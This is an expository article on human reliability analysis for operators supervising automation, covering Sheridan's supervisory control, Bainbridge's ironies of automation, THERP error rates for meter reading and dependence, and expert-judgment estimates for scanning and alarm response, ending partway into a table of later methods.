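# Human operators as supervisors of automation: why monitoring a computer is harder to assess than reading gauges

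## From operating a machine by hand to supervising a computer

In supervisory control, a computer controls a process while a person sets its goals, monitors it and intervenes when needed. Pilots do this when the autopilot flies the aircraft, and operators of power stations and chemical plants do it for much of a shift. The computer is a form of automation, which means any machine or program, including an AI system, that does work a person used to do. The person is there partly to catch the automation's failures, so anyone judging the safety of the person and computer together needs some idea of how often the person will miss them.

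Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the set of methods engineers use to estimate how likely people are to fail at tasks on which a system's safety depends. It is older than most computerised control rooms. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) traces it to the American psychologist Alan Swain, who spent the 1960s with colleagues at Sandia Laboratories collecting data on human performance, mainly to support the reliable assembly of nuclear weapons. Assembly by hand produces many errors to count, far more than supervising a computer does.

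### One tank, run three ways

In a chemical plant, for example, liquid enters a tank through a valve at the top, and the plant draws it off at the bottom at a rate that varies through the day. The level should stay near five metres, and the tank overflows at eight.

In the oldest arrangement, an operator reads a gauge every ten minutes and adjusts a valve slightly. That makes 144 readings a day and more than 52,000 a year, and at each one the operator could misread the gauge or turn the valve the wrong way. An observer with a second gauge could record these errors and have a usable error rate within weeks.

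Now the plant installs an automatic controller. A sensor measures the level, the controller compares the measurement with a chosen value (the set point) and moves the valve, and the sensor then measures the result. Engineers call this closing the loop. The operator no longer turns the valve and instead watches for a stuck sensor or a jammed valve. If such faults occur twice a year, the observer with the notebook would need fifty years to see a hundred of them.

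In the last arrangement, a computer runs the whole plant. The operator enters how much product the plant should make by Friday, and the computer sets the tank's level and adjusts it as production changes. The operator deals with exceptions, such as an early delivery or a pump out for repair. The tank's level is now one number among several hundred, and the correct level is no longer always five metres. To recognise a wrong level, the operator has to know what it should be at that hour.

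### Sheridan's five activities

The usual account of this job comes from Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who chaired a workshop of nine specialists in 1983. Their report, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), explains the term "supervisory control" by analogy with an office. A manager gives general directions to staff, who turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In supervisory control, the computer takes the place of the staff.

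The supervisor's work then runs in a cycle of five activities. Planning means deciding what the computer should do, such as how full to keep the tank before a holiday weekend, and when to shut it down. Instructing means entering that plan as a set point and perhaps some alarm limits. Monitoring means watching the automatic operation, which is usually normal, and making small adjustments. Intervening means interrupting the automatic control, for example by closing the inlet valve by hand when the sensor has stuck. Learning means using experience to plan better the next time, perhaps after noticing that the sensor reads high in cold weather. The supervisor monitors and adjusts at very short intervals, while the lessons from experience change the planning only slowly.

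Some of these activities are easier to assess than others. A wrong set point appears in the computer's log, and operators enter set points often enough for an assessor to count the mistakes. Monitoring leaves almost no trace, so when the controller works, an attentive operator and a daydreaming one produce the same record.

Sheridan and Hennessy also give the term a strict and a broad sense, which helps separate two changes that people often confuse. In the strict sense, the computer closes the loop. In the broad sense, it may only process data for display, or expand the operator's short command into detailed actions, without acting on the results. In both cases the operator sees everything through the computer and may not know whether it is closing the loop.

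Suppose the plant replaces the tank's gauge with a number on a screen and the valve's handwheel with an on-screen button, but leaves every adjustment to the operator. The job is still manual control. There are still 144 readings a day, and the notebook method works as before, although people may misread screens more or less often than dials. Conversely, if a plant with brass gauges and no screens has an automatic regulator on the tank, its operator is already a supervisor. The computer can be very simple. The 1984 report counts the relays that close a lift's doors, with an attendant who presses a button to reopen them. Becoming a supervisor takes away most of the occasions on which anyone could see the operator err. Studies of screen-reading cannot make up for that loss, because switching from dials to screens changes only how the operator gets information.

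### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that supervising automation is harder than the manual job it replaced. That may be part of why supervision is hard to assess. Bainbridge criticized designers who regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them. She pointed out that designers make errors too, and that these can be a major source of operating trouble. A designer who automates everything possible also leaves the operator with whatever was too difficult to automate. On the tank, the controller takes over steady running, while the operator still handles the awkward start-ups and the jammed valve.

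The operator also has to monitor, which people do badly. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from around 1950 to support the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write down the readings does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

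A good controller can also hide a fault. Suppose the tank springs a small leak. The controller opens the inlet valve a little further, and the gauge still shows five metres. As the leak grows, the controller opens the valve more, and the level starts to fall only once the valve is fully open and the leak is large. An operator working the valve by hand would probably have wondered days earlier why it had to be open so far.

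Her strongest claim is that if a plant uses a computer to make decisions because it weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, then the person cannot check those decisions as they happen, only judge whether they look acceptable. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. That seems right for the computer that runs the whole plant but too strong for the simple controller, since anyone who looks can see that a tank at seven and a half metres is too full. How widely the argument applies depends on whether the operator can independently tell a good result from a bad one.

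Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be no better than a novice when something has gone wrong and the job requires more skill than usual. Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor called to a failing tank by an alarm does not have that time. Bainbridge suggested short spells of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible, but admitted that operators cannot use a simulator to rehearse a fault nobody has thought of.

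The paper draws on scattered studies to give reasons to expect that supervisors will miss failures and handle some of them clumsily, but it gives no rate for either. Its influence has still been large. Strauch, in *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute that borrows her title, found about 1,800 scholarly works citing the original and judged the problems she raised still unresolved. He wrote that researchers before her had generally assumed they could predict an operator's performance much as they predicted a mechanical part's. One early model of a pilot assumed that the pilot would remember the steps and carry them out in the right order.

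Bainbridge ended her discussion of training by suggesting that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training that person. Because operators in these plants intervene so rarely, assessors also have the fewest actions to count.

### What counts as an error

The standard terms for human error come from manual operation. The *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) defines an error as an action outside the limits the system can tolerate. The term implies no blame. The human error probability (HEP) is the number of errors of a given kind divided by the number of opportunities to make them. If the tank's operator misreads the gauge 52 times in 52,000 readings, the HEP for that task is 0.001.

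An error of omission is a failure to do something the task requires, such as skipping the three o'clock reading. An error of commission is doing something wrong or not required, such as opening the inlet when the level required closing it, or needlessly shutting a valve on the neighbouring tank. Swain and Guttmann call unrequired acts the weak link in human reliability analysis because no analyst can foresee them all. A performance-shaping factor is a condition that raises or lowers the error probability, such as poor light on the gauge or being in the twelfth hour of a shift.

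Describing supervision requires three more terms. A demand is an occasion on which the automation has failed and the operator ought to notice and act, such as when the sensor has stuck at five metres and the tank is still filling. A miss occurs when the operator doesn't notice the failure, or notices it too late, such as when liquid is already running down the outside of the tank. The miss rate is misses divided by demands, which makes it a human error probability with a much smaller denominator than usual. A false alarm occurs when the operator intervenes or reports a failure while the automation is working properly, for example by distrusting a correct reading and shutting the inlet. The two rates need to be considered together, because an operator who shut the inlet at every flicker of the display would hardly ever miss a failure but would make the plant impossible to run.

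Demands are rare, and it is not always obvious what counts as one. For example, on the night of 10 December 2005 a pipeline was filling Tank 912 with petrol at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London. *Buncefield*, the official account by the COMAH Competent Authority, Britain's regulator for major accident hazards, records that at 03:05 the level on the control-room screen stopped rising while the tank went on filling. All three alarms on the gauge used that same stuck signal, so none could sound. A separate high-level switch should have shut off the flow, but it did not work because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its lever in the working position. Petrol began to spill at 05:37, and the vapour exploded soon after six.

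For two and a half hours during a delivery, the screen showed a flat line. Control room staff normally relied on alarms, and the COMAH Competent Authority concluded that they had no means of being alerted. Unlike a misread gauge, this event could be recorded either as one miss in one demand or as an equipment failure that placed no fair demand on the operator, depending on what the assessor thinks a supervisor ought to see.

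### Why assessors want a number

Assessors put up with these difficulties because their calculations have a slot for the operator. A safety analysis of the tank starts from how often the level control fails and multiplies by the chance that each safeguard fails as well:

overflows per year = control failures per year × chance that the operator misses the failure × chance that the high-level switch fails

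In an invented example, if the control fails dangerously once in ten years, the operator misses one such failure in ten, and the switch fails one time in a hundred, the tank overflows once in 10,000 years. If we assume instead that the operator misses one failure in a thousand, the estimate becomes once in a million years, which makes the tank look a hundred times safer even though nothing in the plant has changed.

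After the Buncefield explosion, British regulators reviewed the analyses that fuel depots had submitted for their own tanks. In *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*, Chambers and Pearson (2011) report that some depots had used an error probability of 0.001 for their operators because it lay in the middle of a range printed in an industry standard. Specialists at the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, regarded 0.001 as very low and wanted strong evidence for it, including an analysis of the task and records of past performance. One engineer said that his company had always used its figures and that he did not know where they came from. Chambers and Pearson add that any measure of an operator's reliability is at best an estimate, and almost certainly less predictable than that of equipment.

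How operator error enters the risk calculation also depends on the job. The Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), the regulator's research arm, uses an annual error rate for operators whose mistakes can start an accident, and an error probability for operators who serve as a safeguard against one. That probability is comparable to a switch's probability of failing when needed. Someone who works the tank's valve by hand is mainly a possible source of accidents. Automating the valve makes that person mainly a safeguard, though a supervisor who enters a wrong set point can still start an accident.

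Failure probabilities can be multiplied only if the failures are independent, and often they are not. Dependence is the degree to which one failure makes another more likely. Swain and Guttmann illustrate it with a technician who calibrates two gauges and has a 0.05 chance of getting each one wrong. Both gauges are wrong one time in 400 if the errors are independent, but one time in 100 if an error on the first raises the chance of an error on the second to 0.20. On the tank, the operator who failed to notice the rising level may also be the person who has to answer the high-level alarm, and Chambers and Pearson warn against crediting that person twice without careful thought. At Buncefield, three alarms ran off the gauge whose failure began the event. Chambers and Pearson point out that a depot cannot claim credit for such alarms.

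Maintenance records can show how often a controller fails, and technicians can test a switch as often as they like. When the operator worked by hand, the figure for human reliability came from the notebook. For a supervisor, that figure has to combine the chance of noticing a rare failure, the chance of then acting correctly and in time, and the dependence between the supervisor and the other safeguards. It is not obvious which of these can be measured.

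## How error rates for reading gauges were counted

Reading a number off a dial is probably the best-measured task an operator does. Psychologists were testing people on it by the 1940s, and their results fed into error rates that nuclear engineers still look up. Those rates come partly from counting errors and partly from judgment.

### The technique

The rates are part of the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain introduced at a symposium in 1962. *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis* (Swain, 1963) set it out for systems of people and machines in general. Swain later applied it to nuclear reactors in WASH-1400, a 1975 American study of reactor accidents. He and Guttmann then wrote the handbook, which appeared as a draft in October 1980 and in final form in 1983. Boring calls THERP the best known and most widely used method of human reliability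 analysis, and finds its main features in most later methods.

An analyst who uses THERP splits a task into steps, gives each step an HEP, adjusts the HEPs for the conditions and combines them. Much of the work comes before any arithmetic. Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, have the analyst visit the plant, walk through the procedure with the people who use it, and list what each step requires. The analyst then draws a tree that branches into success and failure at every step, and looks up the HEPs.

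Suppose the operator has to correct a high level in the tank using a valve control on a panel. The operator reads the meter (HEP 0.003), picks the right control from a group that differ only in their labels (0.003), and turns it the right way (0.0005). The probability that all three steps go right is 0.997 × 0.997 × 0.9995, or 0.9935, so the task fails about once in 154 attempts.

Those figures assume ordinary conditions and a rested, experienced operator. For an operator under moderately high stress, Swain and Guttmann double the HEPs if the task follows a written procedure step by step, and multiply them by five if the operator has to keep interpreting the plant and making decisions. For a novice, the multipliers are four and ten. In the example, doubling gives a failure probability of about 0.013, and multiplying by five gives 0.032. An analyst's choice between the two task types can therefore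 change the result more than any refinement in how people read dials. Swain and Guttmann wrote that the multipliers came from their own judgment.

The analyst also has to allow for recovery, because an HEP in the handbook is the chance that an error happens, whether or not anyone corrects it. Swain and Guttmann use the example of a car key. A driver who starts the car three times a day, with an HEP of 0.01 for trying the key upside down, will do so about once a month. The driver always notices, so the error never matters, but it still counts towards the 0.01. On the tank, the next reading ten minutes later may reveal a misread level.

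Bell and Swain restrict the method mostly to actions that people are directed to take. They leave out sabotage, and analysts only occasionally consider actions outside the procedure. The standard figures also assume licensed staff with at least six months in the job, tolerable light and noise, and no protective clothing.

### Sixty errors in 2,520 readings

The 0.003 error rate for reading a meter derives from an experiment that Murrell and colleagues published in 1958. British naval chief petty officers read various standard power meters aloud from several distances. About half the readings had two digits and half had three. At 30 inches, roughly the distance at which a control-room operator reads a meter, they made 60 errors in 2,520 readings, a rate of 0.024. With that many readings, chance alone would rarely move the measured rate outside about 0.018 to 0.030.

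Researchers agreed less on what counted as an error. Murrell's group accepted an answer one unit out in the last digit, so 147 or 149 would pass if the pointer stood at 148. In a 1967 experiment, Chapanis and Scarpa counted any wrong digit as an error, and people got 5% of their two-digit readings wrong. Neither standard suits a power station. Swain and Guttmann pointed out that a meter is usually accurate only to about 3% of its full scale, so an operator who is out by one or two units in a hundred has lost no useful accuracy.

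Swain and Guttmann needed the rate of larger errors, but Murrell's report did not give the sizes of the errors. They turned to a 1970 study by Guttmann and Finley, in which people estimated a pointer's position between two marks on a scale. When the scorers widened the tolerance from one-tenth to two-tenths of a division, the number of errors fell by more than a factor of ten. Swain and Guttmann assumed that the petty officers' errors would fall in the same way, so they divided 0.024 by ten to get 0.0024. They then rounded up to 0.003 to allow for operators who read from further away. WASH-1400 had already used 0.003, so the calculation was more a check on that number than its source.

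The division by ten is the weak step because it applies a ratio from one set of people and scales to another, and no one counted the petty officers' gross errors to check it. Still, the reduction was modest by the standards of the time. In 1962, Payne and Altman had multiplied laboratory error rates by 0.008, a 125-fold reduction, to get rates for certain maintenance tasks. Swain and Guttmann generally justified such reductions by arguing that university experimenters often make a task artificially hard and score it strictly, which makes people look worse than they are at work.

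There was less evidence for digital readouts. In 1963 Zeff had people read four-digit digital clocks as fast as they could. Each clock disappeared as soon as the person began to write, so nobody could look again. They made four errors in 800 trials, an error rate of 0.005. With so few errors, the true rate could easily have been anywhere from about 0.0014 to 0.013. The count also included errors of memory and writing. Swain and Guttmann had no second experiment to draw on, but they judged that the rate for reading alone would be no higher than 0.001, a fifth of Zeff's figure. They reasoned that a plant operator has time to look twice and reads one number on its own instead of a rapid series.

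Operators often need to know only whether a pointer is within its limits, a task called check-reading. An existing collection of error data gave an error rate of about 0.001 for a meter with limit marks on its face, and an experiment by Kurke in 1956 found more than twice as many errors without the marks. That suggested a rate of 0.002 for an unmarked meter. Swain and Guttmann, who sometimes adjusted estimates downwards, raised this one to 0.003 because a control room is less orderly than Kurke's laboratory.

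The 1980 draft gives these values:

| Task | HEP | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Read a value from an analogue meter | 0.003 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| Read a value from a digital readout | 0.001 | 0.0005 to 0.005 |
| Read a value from a chart recorder | 0.006 | 0.002 to 0.02 |
| Read a value from a graph | 0.01 | 0.005 to 0.05 |
| Check-read a meter with clear limit marks | 0.001 | 0.0005 to 0.005 |
| Check-read a meter with limit marks that are hard to see | 0.002 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
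| Check-read a meter without limit marks | 0.003 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| Recognise that the instrument is jammed, with nothing to alert the reader | 0.1 | 0.02 to 0.2 |

Bell and Swain, whose procedure accompanies the 1983 final edition, explain that the bounds, which also rest on subjective judgment, mark roughly the 5th and 95th percentiles of the error probabilities expected across different circumstances. They are not statistical confidence limits, though they look like them. Bell and Swain add that most of the final edition's HEPs are extrapolated from similar tasks outside nuclear plants, and they tell analysts to use better data wherever they can find it. In the draft, Swain and Guttmann had called their tables an "interim" data bank and expected experience to expose mistakes in it.

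Even with all these adjustments, the error rate for reading meters has an advantage over many other engineering figures because the experiment can be repeated. Anyone who doubts the division by ten can have a few operators read meters, count only the errors that would matter in the plant, and get an answer within days.

### Two people reading the same gauge

If one person misreads a meter three times in a thousand, two people reading it independently would both be wrong with probability 0.003 × 0.003, or 0.000009, which is about once in 111,000 readings. But two people in a control room are not fully independent, because they share the same bad light and the same training, and the second may have heard what the first one said.

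Swain and Guttmann handle this with five levels of dependence. The formulas below give the chance that the second reader fails when the first has already failed, where N is the second reader's ordinary HEP. The last two columns show the results for a meter, with N = 0.003.

| Dependence | Second reader's HEP after the first fails | For a meter | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.003 | 0.000009 |
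| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.053 | 0.00016 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.145 | 0.0004 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.50 | 0.0015 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.003 |

The formula for moderate dependence is easier to follow as a mixture of two cases. When the first reader fails, the second repeats the failure one time in seven. The other six times, the second reader works independently and fails with the usual probability N. For the meter, the second reader's probability of failing after the first has failed is therefore (1 + 6 × 0.003) / 7 = 0.145. Multiplying by the first reader's 0.003 gives about 0.0004, or once in 2,300 readings, which is almost fifty times the rate for independent readers. The second reader still errs three times in a thousand overall, but the errors now tend to fall on the same occasions as the first reader's.

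Improving the second reader therefore soon stops helping. Under moderate dependence, even a second reader with an HEP of zero would fail one time in seven after the first had failed, so adding that person cuts the error rate by at most a factor of seven. Under high dependence, the limit is a factor of two.

The analyst chooses the level of dependence. Swain and Guttmann preferred conditional probabilities measured at the workplace and offered the formulas for cases without such measurements. For an operator and a shift supervisor handling an abnormal event together, they advised assuming moderate to high dependence. They said the most common mistake in these analyses was to forget dependence altogether. That mistake can greatly change the result, since the pair's error rate varies more than three-hundredfold across the table, even though the underlying reading experiments are the same.

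### McRuer's model of manual tracking

Control engineers had a separate success with a task that requires the operator to act continuously. In the 1960s the American engineer Duane McRuer and his colleagues studied tracking, where a person watches an error on a display and moves a control to remove it, much as a pilot keeps the wings level in gusty air. In a typical experiment, a preset mixture of slow and fast sine waves pushes a dot away from the centre of a screen, and the person uses a stick to bring it back. Comparing the stick's movement with the dot's at each frequency shows how strongly and how late the person responded.

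McRuer found that people adapt to the machine. If the stick sets the dot's speed, they push it in proportion to the error. If it sets the dot's position directly, they move it gradually, for as long as an error remains. If it sets the dot's acceleration, which is much harder, they learn to respond to how fast the error is changing as well as to its size. In each case the person makes up for the machine, so that the two together behave in nearly the same way:

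Yp(jω) × Yc(jω) ≈ ωc × e^(−jωτ) / (jω)

Here Yp describes how the person responds to the visible error, Yc describes how the machine responds to the stick, and ω is the frequency of the movement in radians per second. The symbol j is the square root of minus one, which engineers use to keep track of timing as well as size. Dividing by jω means the person and machine together correct the error at a rate proportional to its size. The term with τ (tau) represents the person's delay, usually a few tenths of a second. The crossover frequency, ωc, is the frequency above which corrections become smaller than the errors they respond to. The crossover model is named after this frequency, and the formula holds best near it.

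An engineer who knows the machine can divide the right-hand side by Yc to predict the form of Yp, the person's response, before anyone touches the stick. The formula also gives a limit on how hard a person can push. The loop becomes unstable once ωc × τ reaches π/2, so someone with a delay of a quarter of a second loses control at a crossover frequency of about 6.3 radians per second. Pushing harder than that makes the dot swing more and more widely.

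It even predicts how much error will remain. At frequencies well below the crossover, the leftover error is about ω/ωc of the disturbance. If the disturbance is spread evenly over frequencies from zero up to some value ωi, averaging the square of that fraction gives

mean squared error / mean squared disturbance ≈ (1/3) × (ωi / ωc)²

When ωi is 1 and ωc is 4, the ratio is 1/48, so the typical error is about a seventh the size of the typical disturbance. An engineer can compare that with a few minutes of recorded tracking.

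The model describes a practised person who gives full attention to one display. Some of the stick's movement, which engineers call the remnant, has no steady relation to the error, and the formula leaves it out. The model also applies only when the person is moving the stick. Once an autopilot corrects the error instead, the pilot's hands are still for most of the flight, and the experimenter has no stick movements to compare with the display.

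### Reading from panels and from screens

THERP's error rates for reading date from the era of dials, so they may not apply to computer screens. Boring (2014), in *Human Reliability Analysis for Digital Human-Machine Interfaces*, notes that the check-reading table in THERP's final edition has one entry for digital indicators and seven for analogue displays. Boring adds that none of the methods commonly used in the American nuclear industry was designed for digital interfaces.

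Massaiu and Fernandes published a direct comparison in 2017. They worked at the Halden Reactor Project, a Norwegian research programme on reactor safety, where colleagues had developed the micro-task method. *Informing HRA by Empirical Data* (Bye, 2018) describes the method as a quick way to collect a lot of data on speed and accuracy by freezing a simulated plant and asking operators short questions about what the displays show. Researchers who use it give up context to collect this much data, and they learn little about how operators understand a developing situation.

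In the main experiment of *HRA Data on Basic Identification Tasks* (Massaiu, 2018), 16 licensed American operators answered 36 questions at a training simulator, using its analogue panels in one trial and an overview display on a 12-inch tablet in the other. Three or four operators took part at a time, each answering alone from a different place in the room. Every question was part of a real control-room task and took less than 20 seconds to answer. Some needed only a glance at an indicator, while others required a comparison or a calculation. Operators could answer "don't know", and could change an answer until they moved on. The statistics cover about 1,100 answers.

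The tablet produced 17% more wrong answers than the panels, but this difference could be due to chance. The kind of question mattered much more. On the panels, questions that needed a calculation produced six times as many errors as the other kinds. When Massaiu sorted the questions by THERP's categories, the type of display made no detectable difference to the overall rate of wrong answers, though the gap between panel and tablet varied somewhat by kind of question.

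That result leaves out the "don't know" answers, which operators gave significantly more often on the tablet. They were also around 20% slower on it, according to *The Assurance of Human Computer Interfaces and Interactions* (Frazer Nash / ONR, 2020), a literature review for Britain's nuclear regulator. The faster operators made fewer errors, so they were not trading accuracy for speed. The tablet did put these operators at a disadvantage, but mostly in time and unanswered questions. The sixteen operators knew their panels and were new to the tablet, so the result is also a poor guide to how they would do after a year with it.

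The experiment left out an important part of using screens, because the operators never had to search through pages for the right display and controlled nothing. *Expanding GOMS-HRA from Analog to Digital Human-Machine Interfaces* (Ulrich and Boring, 2018) treats moving between windows as one way digital interfaces change the operator's task. Some evidence suggests that using a digital interface is harder overall. The Frazer Nash review describes a study by Liu and Li in which 69 nuclear operators rated digital control rooms as more complex than conventional ones. It also cites a 2010 assessment for the British regulator, which found THERP and two related methods about ten times too optimistic compared with published data on people using computers. The assessors had sparse data, which paradoxically showed people completing whole missions more reliably than they pressed individual on-screen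 buttons.

A second set of results shows that even simple error rates do not generalize well. Nine Swedish operators answered similar questions at Halden's simulator, on conventional and newer screen designs. Their error rates differed greatly from the Americans', and they found calculation no harder than checking an indicator, whereas under THERP it is ten times harder. A Korean method assigns reading a simple value an error rate thirty times that of verifying an indicator's state, yet in both experiments reading a simple value was the easiest kind of question. Massaiu also described the Americans' overall error rates as high. According to the Frazer Nash review, possible reasons include that the operators did not know the particular plant and that they may have competed with one another.

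On this evidence, the screen adds little to the difficulty, at least once the right page is open. How the operator has to use the number matters more, and an error rate measured in one control room may not predict the rate in another. The experimenters could still find this out by counting errors, because they knew the right answer to every question and had hundreds of responses to score.

### Four conditions for counting

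*Use of IDHEAS to Generalize Human Performance Data* (Xing and Chang, 2018) describes ideal error data, in which the same people would repeat the same task thousands of times in an identical context, then do the same in every other context. The experiments on dials, clocks and tracking fell well short of that, but they met four conditions that made it possible to count errors.

Murrell's petty officers had a clear cue for each reading. They knew when to read and which meter to look at, so they never had to decide whether something deserved their attention. Each reading also had a known right answer, because the experimenter knew where the pointer stood, and an observable response, because the officers spoke each number aloud. The task was repeated many times, which was necessary because at the handbook's error rate of 0.003, even 2,520 readings would produce only seven or eight errors, and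 a hundred would most likely produce none. In tracking, the drifting dot is the cue, the centre of the screen is the right answer, and the operator responds with the stick many times a minute.

American nuclear plants had to report certain events to the regulator, but Swain and Guttmann warned against estimating the error rate for a daily task by dividing the reported errors by the number of days. Operators correct many of their errors before anything reportable happens, so the reports leave out an unknown number of errors. For errors of judgment there were too few cases, and in their 1980 draft they declined to give a human error probability (HEP). They also doubted some of the recorded cases, because aircraft accident investigators had often blamed a pilot's judgment when the pilot had clearly had trouble reading an instrument.

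Suppose a tank's gauge sticks at five metres while the level rises, and the operator writes down "5.0". The operator has read the gauge correctly but missed the jam. In their table, Swain and Guttmann put the chance of failing to recognise a jammed instrument at 0.1, more than thirty times the chance of misreading the meter. This failure is harder to count than a misreading because gauges seldom jam, nothing prompts the operator to doubt the gauge, the operator cannot see the actual level in the tank, and the log entry looks exactly like the one from the day before.

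## Error rates for monitoring that rest on expert judgment

Swain and Guttmann could start from sixty errors in 2,520 readings when estimating how often people misread a meter, but they found no data in the literature on how often operators fail to notice that one meter among hundreds shows a value it shouldn't. They estimated those rates from their own experience and from interviews with control-room staff, and said so. These estimates, in the 1980 draft's chapters on displays and alarms, are the closest thing THERP has to a miss rate for a supervisor.

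### Scanning the panels

Swain and Guttmann pictured an operator who begins a shift by looking over all the control boards and then glances over the more changeable displays about once an hour. Suppose the tank's level meter stands outside the marks for its normal range, no alarm has sounded, and nobody has asked the operator to read that meter. They assumed a 0.95 chance that the operator notices at the first scan and a 0.1 chance at the eighth, an hour before the shift ends. To fill in the scans between, they joined the two values with an exponential curve, which makes each chance a fixed fraction of the one before:

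chance of noticing at scan k = 0.95 × 0.725^(k − 1)

The eight values are 0.95, 0.69, 0.50, 0.36, 0.26, 0.19, 0.14 and 0.10. Two of them are guesses, and the other six were calculated from them. Each value applies only if the operator has missed the wrong reading at every earlier scan. The decline reflects tiredness and boredom, and also habit, since an operator who has once looked at a wrong reading without reacting has started to accept it as normal. Swain and Guttmann thought the shape of the decline broadly agreed with what was known about detection over time, though they also called it conjectural.

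For other displays they started from a 0.05 chance of a miss at the first scan, a guess with no evidence behind it, and multiplied it by ratios that have some. In check-reading, they had given a meter without limit marks three times the error rate of a clearly marked one, a ratio based partly on Kurke's experiment. They applied the same ratio to scanning, which raised the chance of a miss at the first scan to 0.15. They used a factor of six for a chart recorder without marks, which gave 0.30.

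Swain and Guttmann estimated that a second operator cuts the chance of a miss at the first scan only from 5% to about 3%. They assumed moderate dependence between two people watching the same panels and supposed, "in the absence of any direct measurement", that both would be available to scan only half the time.

Status lamps have the highest estimated error rate. A green lamp lit where a red one should be hardly stands out on a panel of similar lamps, and some operators said they never checked certain displays unless something prompted them. Swain and Guttmann's best order-of-magnitude estimate for the chance of missing a wrong lamp is 0.99 per scan. If each of three daily shifts scans the panel once, independently, the chance that nobody notices in 30 days is 0.99 to the 90th power, or about 0.40. In the model, a fault still unnoticed after 30 days stays unnoticed until something else draws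 attention to it. Lamps of this kind showed the position of the emergency feedwater valves at Three Mile Island, the American reactor that partly melted in 1979.

### Changing one guess

The chance that an operator misses the level meter at all of the first four scans is 0.05 × 0.31 × 0.50 × 0.64, or about 0.5%. If the operator instead has an even chance of noticing it at the first scan, and the value at the eighth stays at 0.1, the chances of noticing it at the first four scans become 0.50, 0.40, 0.32 and 0.25. Changing that one assumption raises the chance of missing the meter all four times to 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.68 × 0.75, or about 15%, which is about thirty times as high.

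A 0.5 chance of a miss at the first scan lies well outside Swain and Guttmann's range of 0.01 to 0.1, which would keep the four-scan figure between about 0.1% and 1.2%. But they chose that range by judgment too, so it reflects how sure they were and cannot rule out 0.5. The other end of the curve has less effect on the four-scan figure, which falls only to about 0.13% if the chance of noticing at the eighth scan rises from 0.1 to 0.3.

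The time at which the fault appears matters even more than the first value. If the level goes wrong halfway through the shift, just before the fifth scan, the operator has four scans left, with chances of noticing the fault of 0.26, 0.19, 0.14 and 0.10, and a chance of about 46% of missing it on all four. Swain and Guttmann recognized that a reading that has just changed ought to be easier to notice than one that has been wrong all day, but that an operator who has seen four good readings expects a fifth, much as an inspector on a good production line stops expecting bad items. They did not know how to quantify either effect, so they assumed that the two cancel and used the same curve. Whether the tank's operator misses one fault in 200 or nearly one in two therefore depends on an assumption that nobody had tested.

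Swain and Guttmann tested one assumption, the shape of their forgetting curve, in a model of inspection rounds outside the control room. In the model, an operator walks round the plant every day without a checklist, and a valve is in the wrong position. They put the chance of missing it at 0.9 on the first day, 0.95 on the second and 0.975 on the third, as the operator gets used to the sight. Over a month of daily rounds, the operator finds the valve only about 20% of the time. If five operators take turns, so that each has five days to forget what the valve looked like, the figure rises to 92%. Swain and Guttmann replaced the forgetting curve with a straight line, got 87%, and concluded that the curve's shape made little difference. They did not test the 0.9 estimate. If the chance of missing the valve on the first day is 0.95 instead, the five operators find it about 72% of the time.

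### When an alarm sounds

An alarm removes the need to search. Swain and Guttmann put the chance that an operator fails to start some response to a single alarm at 0.0001, far lower than the estimates for scanning but no better supported. They wrote that no data existed for it. They knew from interviews only that operators occasionally silenced an alarm and then forgot about it.

The control rooms of the time made it easy for operators to forget an alarm. Each reactor had 400 to 750 alarm lights, and 20 or more were normally lit for conditions that needed no immediate action. Operators estimated that between 15% and 50% of alarms were false. In some plants they wedged a coin into the button that silenced the horn. Swain and Guttmann thought that a history of false alarms could raise the error rate of 0.0001 tenfold or more, and they used data on guard duty as evidence.

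When several alarms sound together, the handbook raises the probability that the operator neglects an alarm from 0.0001 for the first to 0.001 for the second, then doubles it for each further alarm, up to about 0.25 for the tenth. It uses doubling rather than another tenfold rise because a burst of alarms also rouses the operator. An analyst seldom knows which alarm the operator will deal with first, so the handbook averages the values. For ten alarms the average is 0.05, with a range from 0.005 to 0.5. At that average, an operator is 500 times as likely to neglect a given alarm as when it sounds alone.

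If something interrupts the operator after the horn stops, Swain and Guttmann put the chance of failing to return to the alarm within a minute of the interruption's end at 0.001. After that minute, they assume that the operator has forgotten the alarm and that its light blends in with the others on the panel, so the operator has a 0.05 chance of noticing it at each scan. If the stuck sensor also drives the alarm, as at Buncefield, the alarm never sounds and only the scanning figures apply.

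A supervisor who notices something must also decide whether the automation is wrong, and the 1980 draft gives no human error probability for errors of judgment. Until plants and simulators produced more data, Swain and Guttmann made the ranges for other tasks wide enough to cover an occasional such error. They added that some errors nuclear plants had recorded as bad judgment came from operators who followed an unsuitable procedure because their training had overemphasised it.

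### How later methods reach a number

Engineers who needed a figure for diagnosis produced one before they had the data. *An Overview of the Evolution of Human Reliability Analysis* (Forester, Cooper and colleagues, 2009) lists more than twenty methods. Some, including the final version of THERP, estimate errors of diagnosis from the time available. Most of the others either start from a table or use experts' direct estimates. The table below lists six of the best known.

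| Method | Starting value | Adjustment | Source of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM-MAUD (1984) | None; tasks with known error rates fix the scale | Experts weight and rate the conditions | Experts, plus the known tasks |
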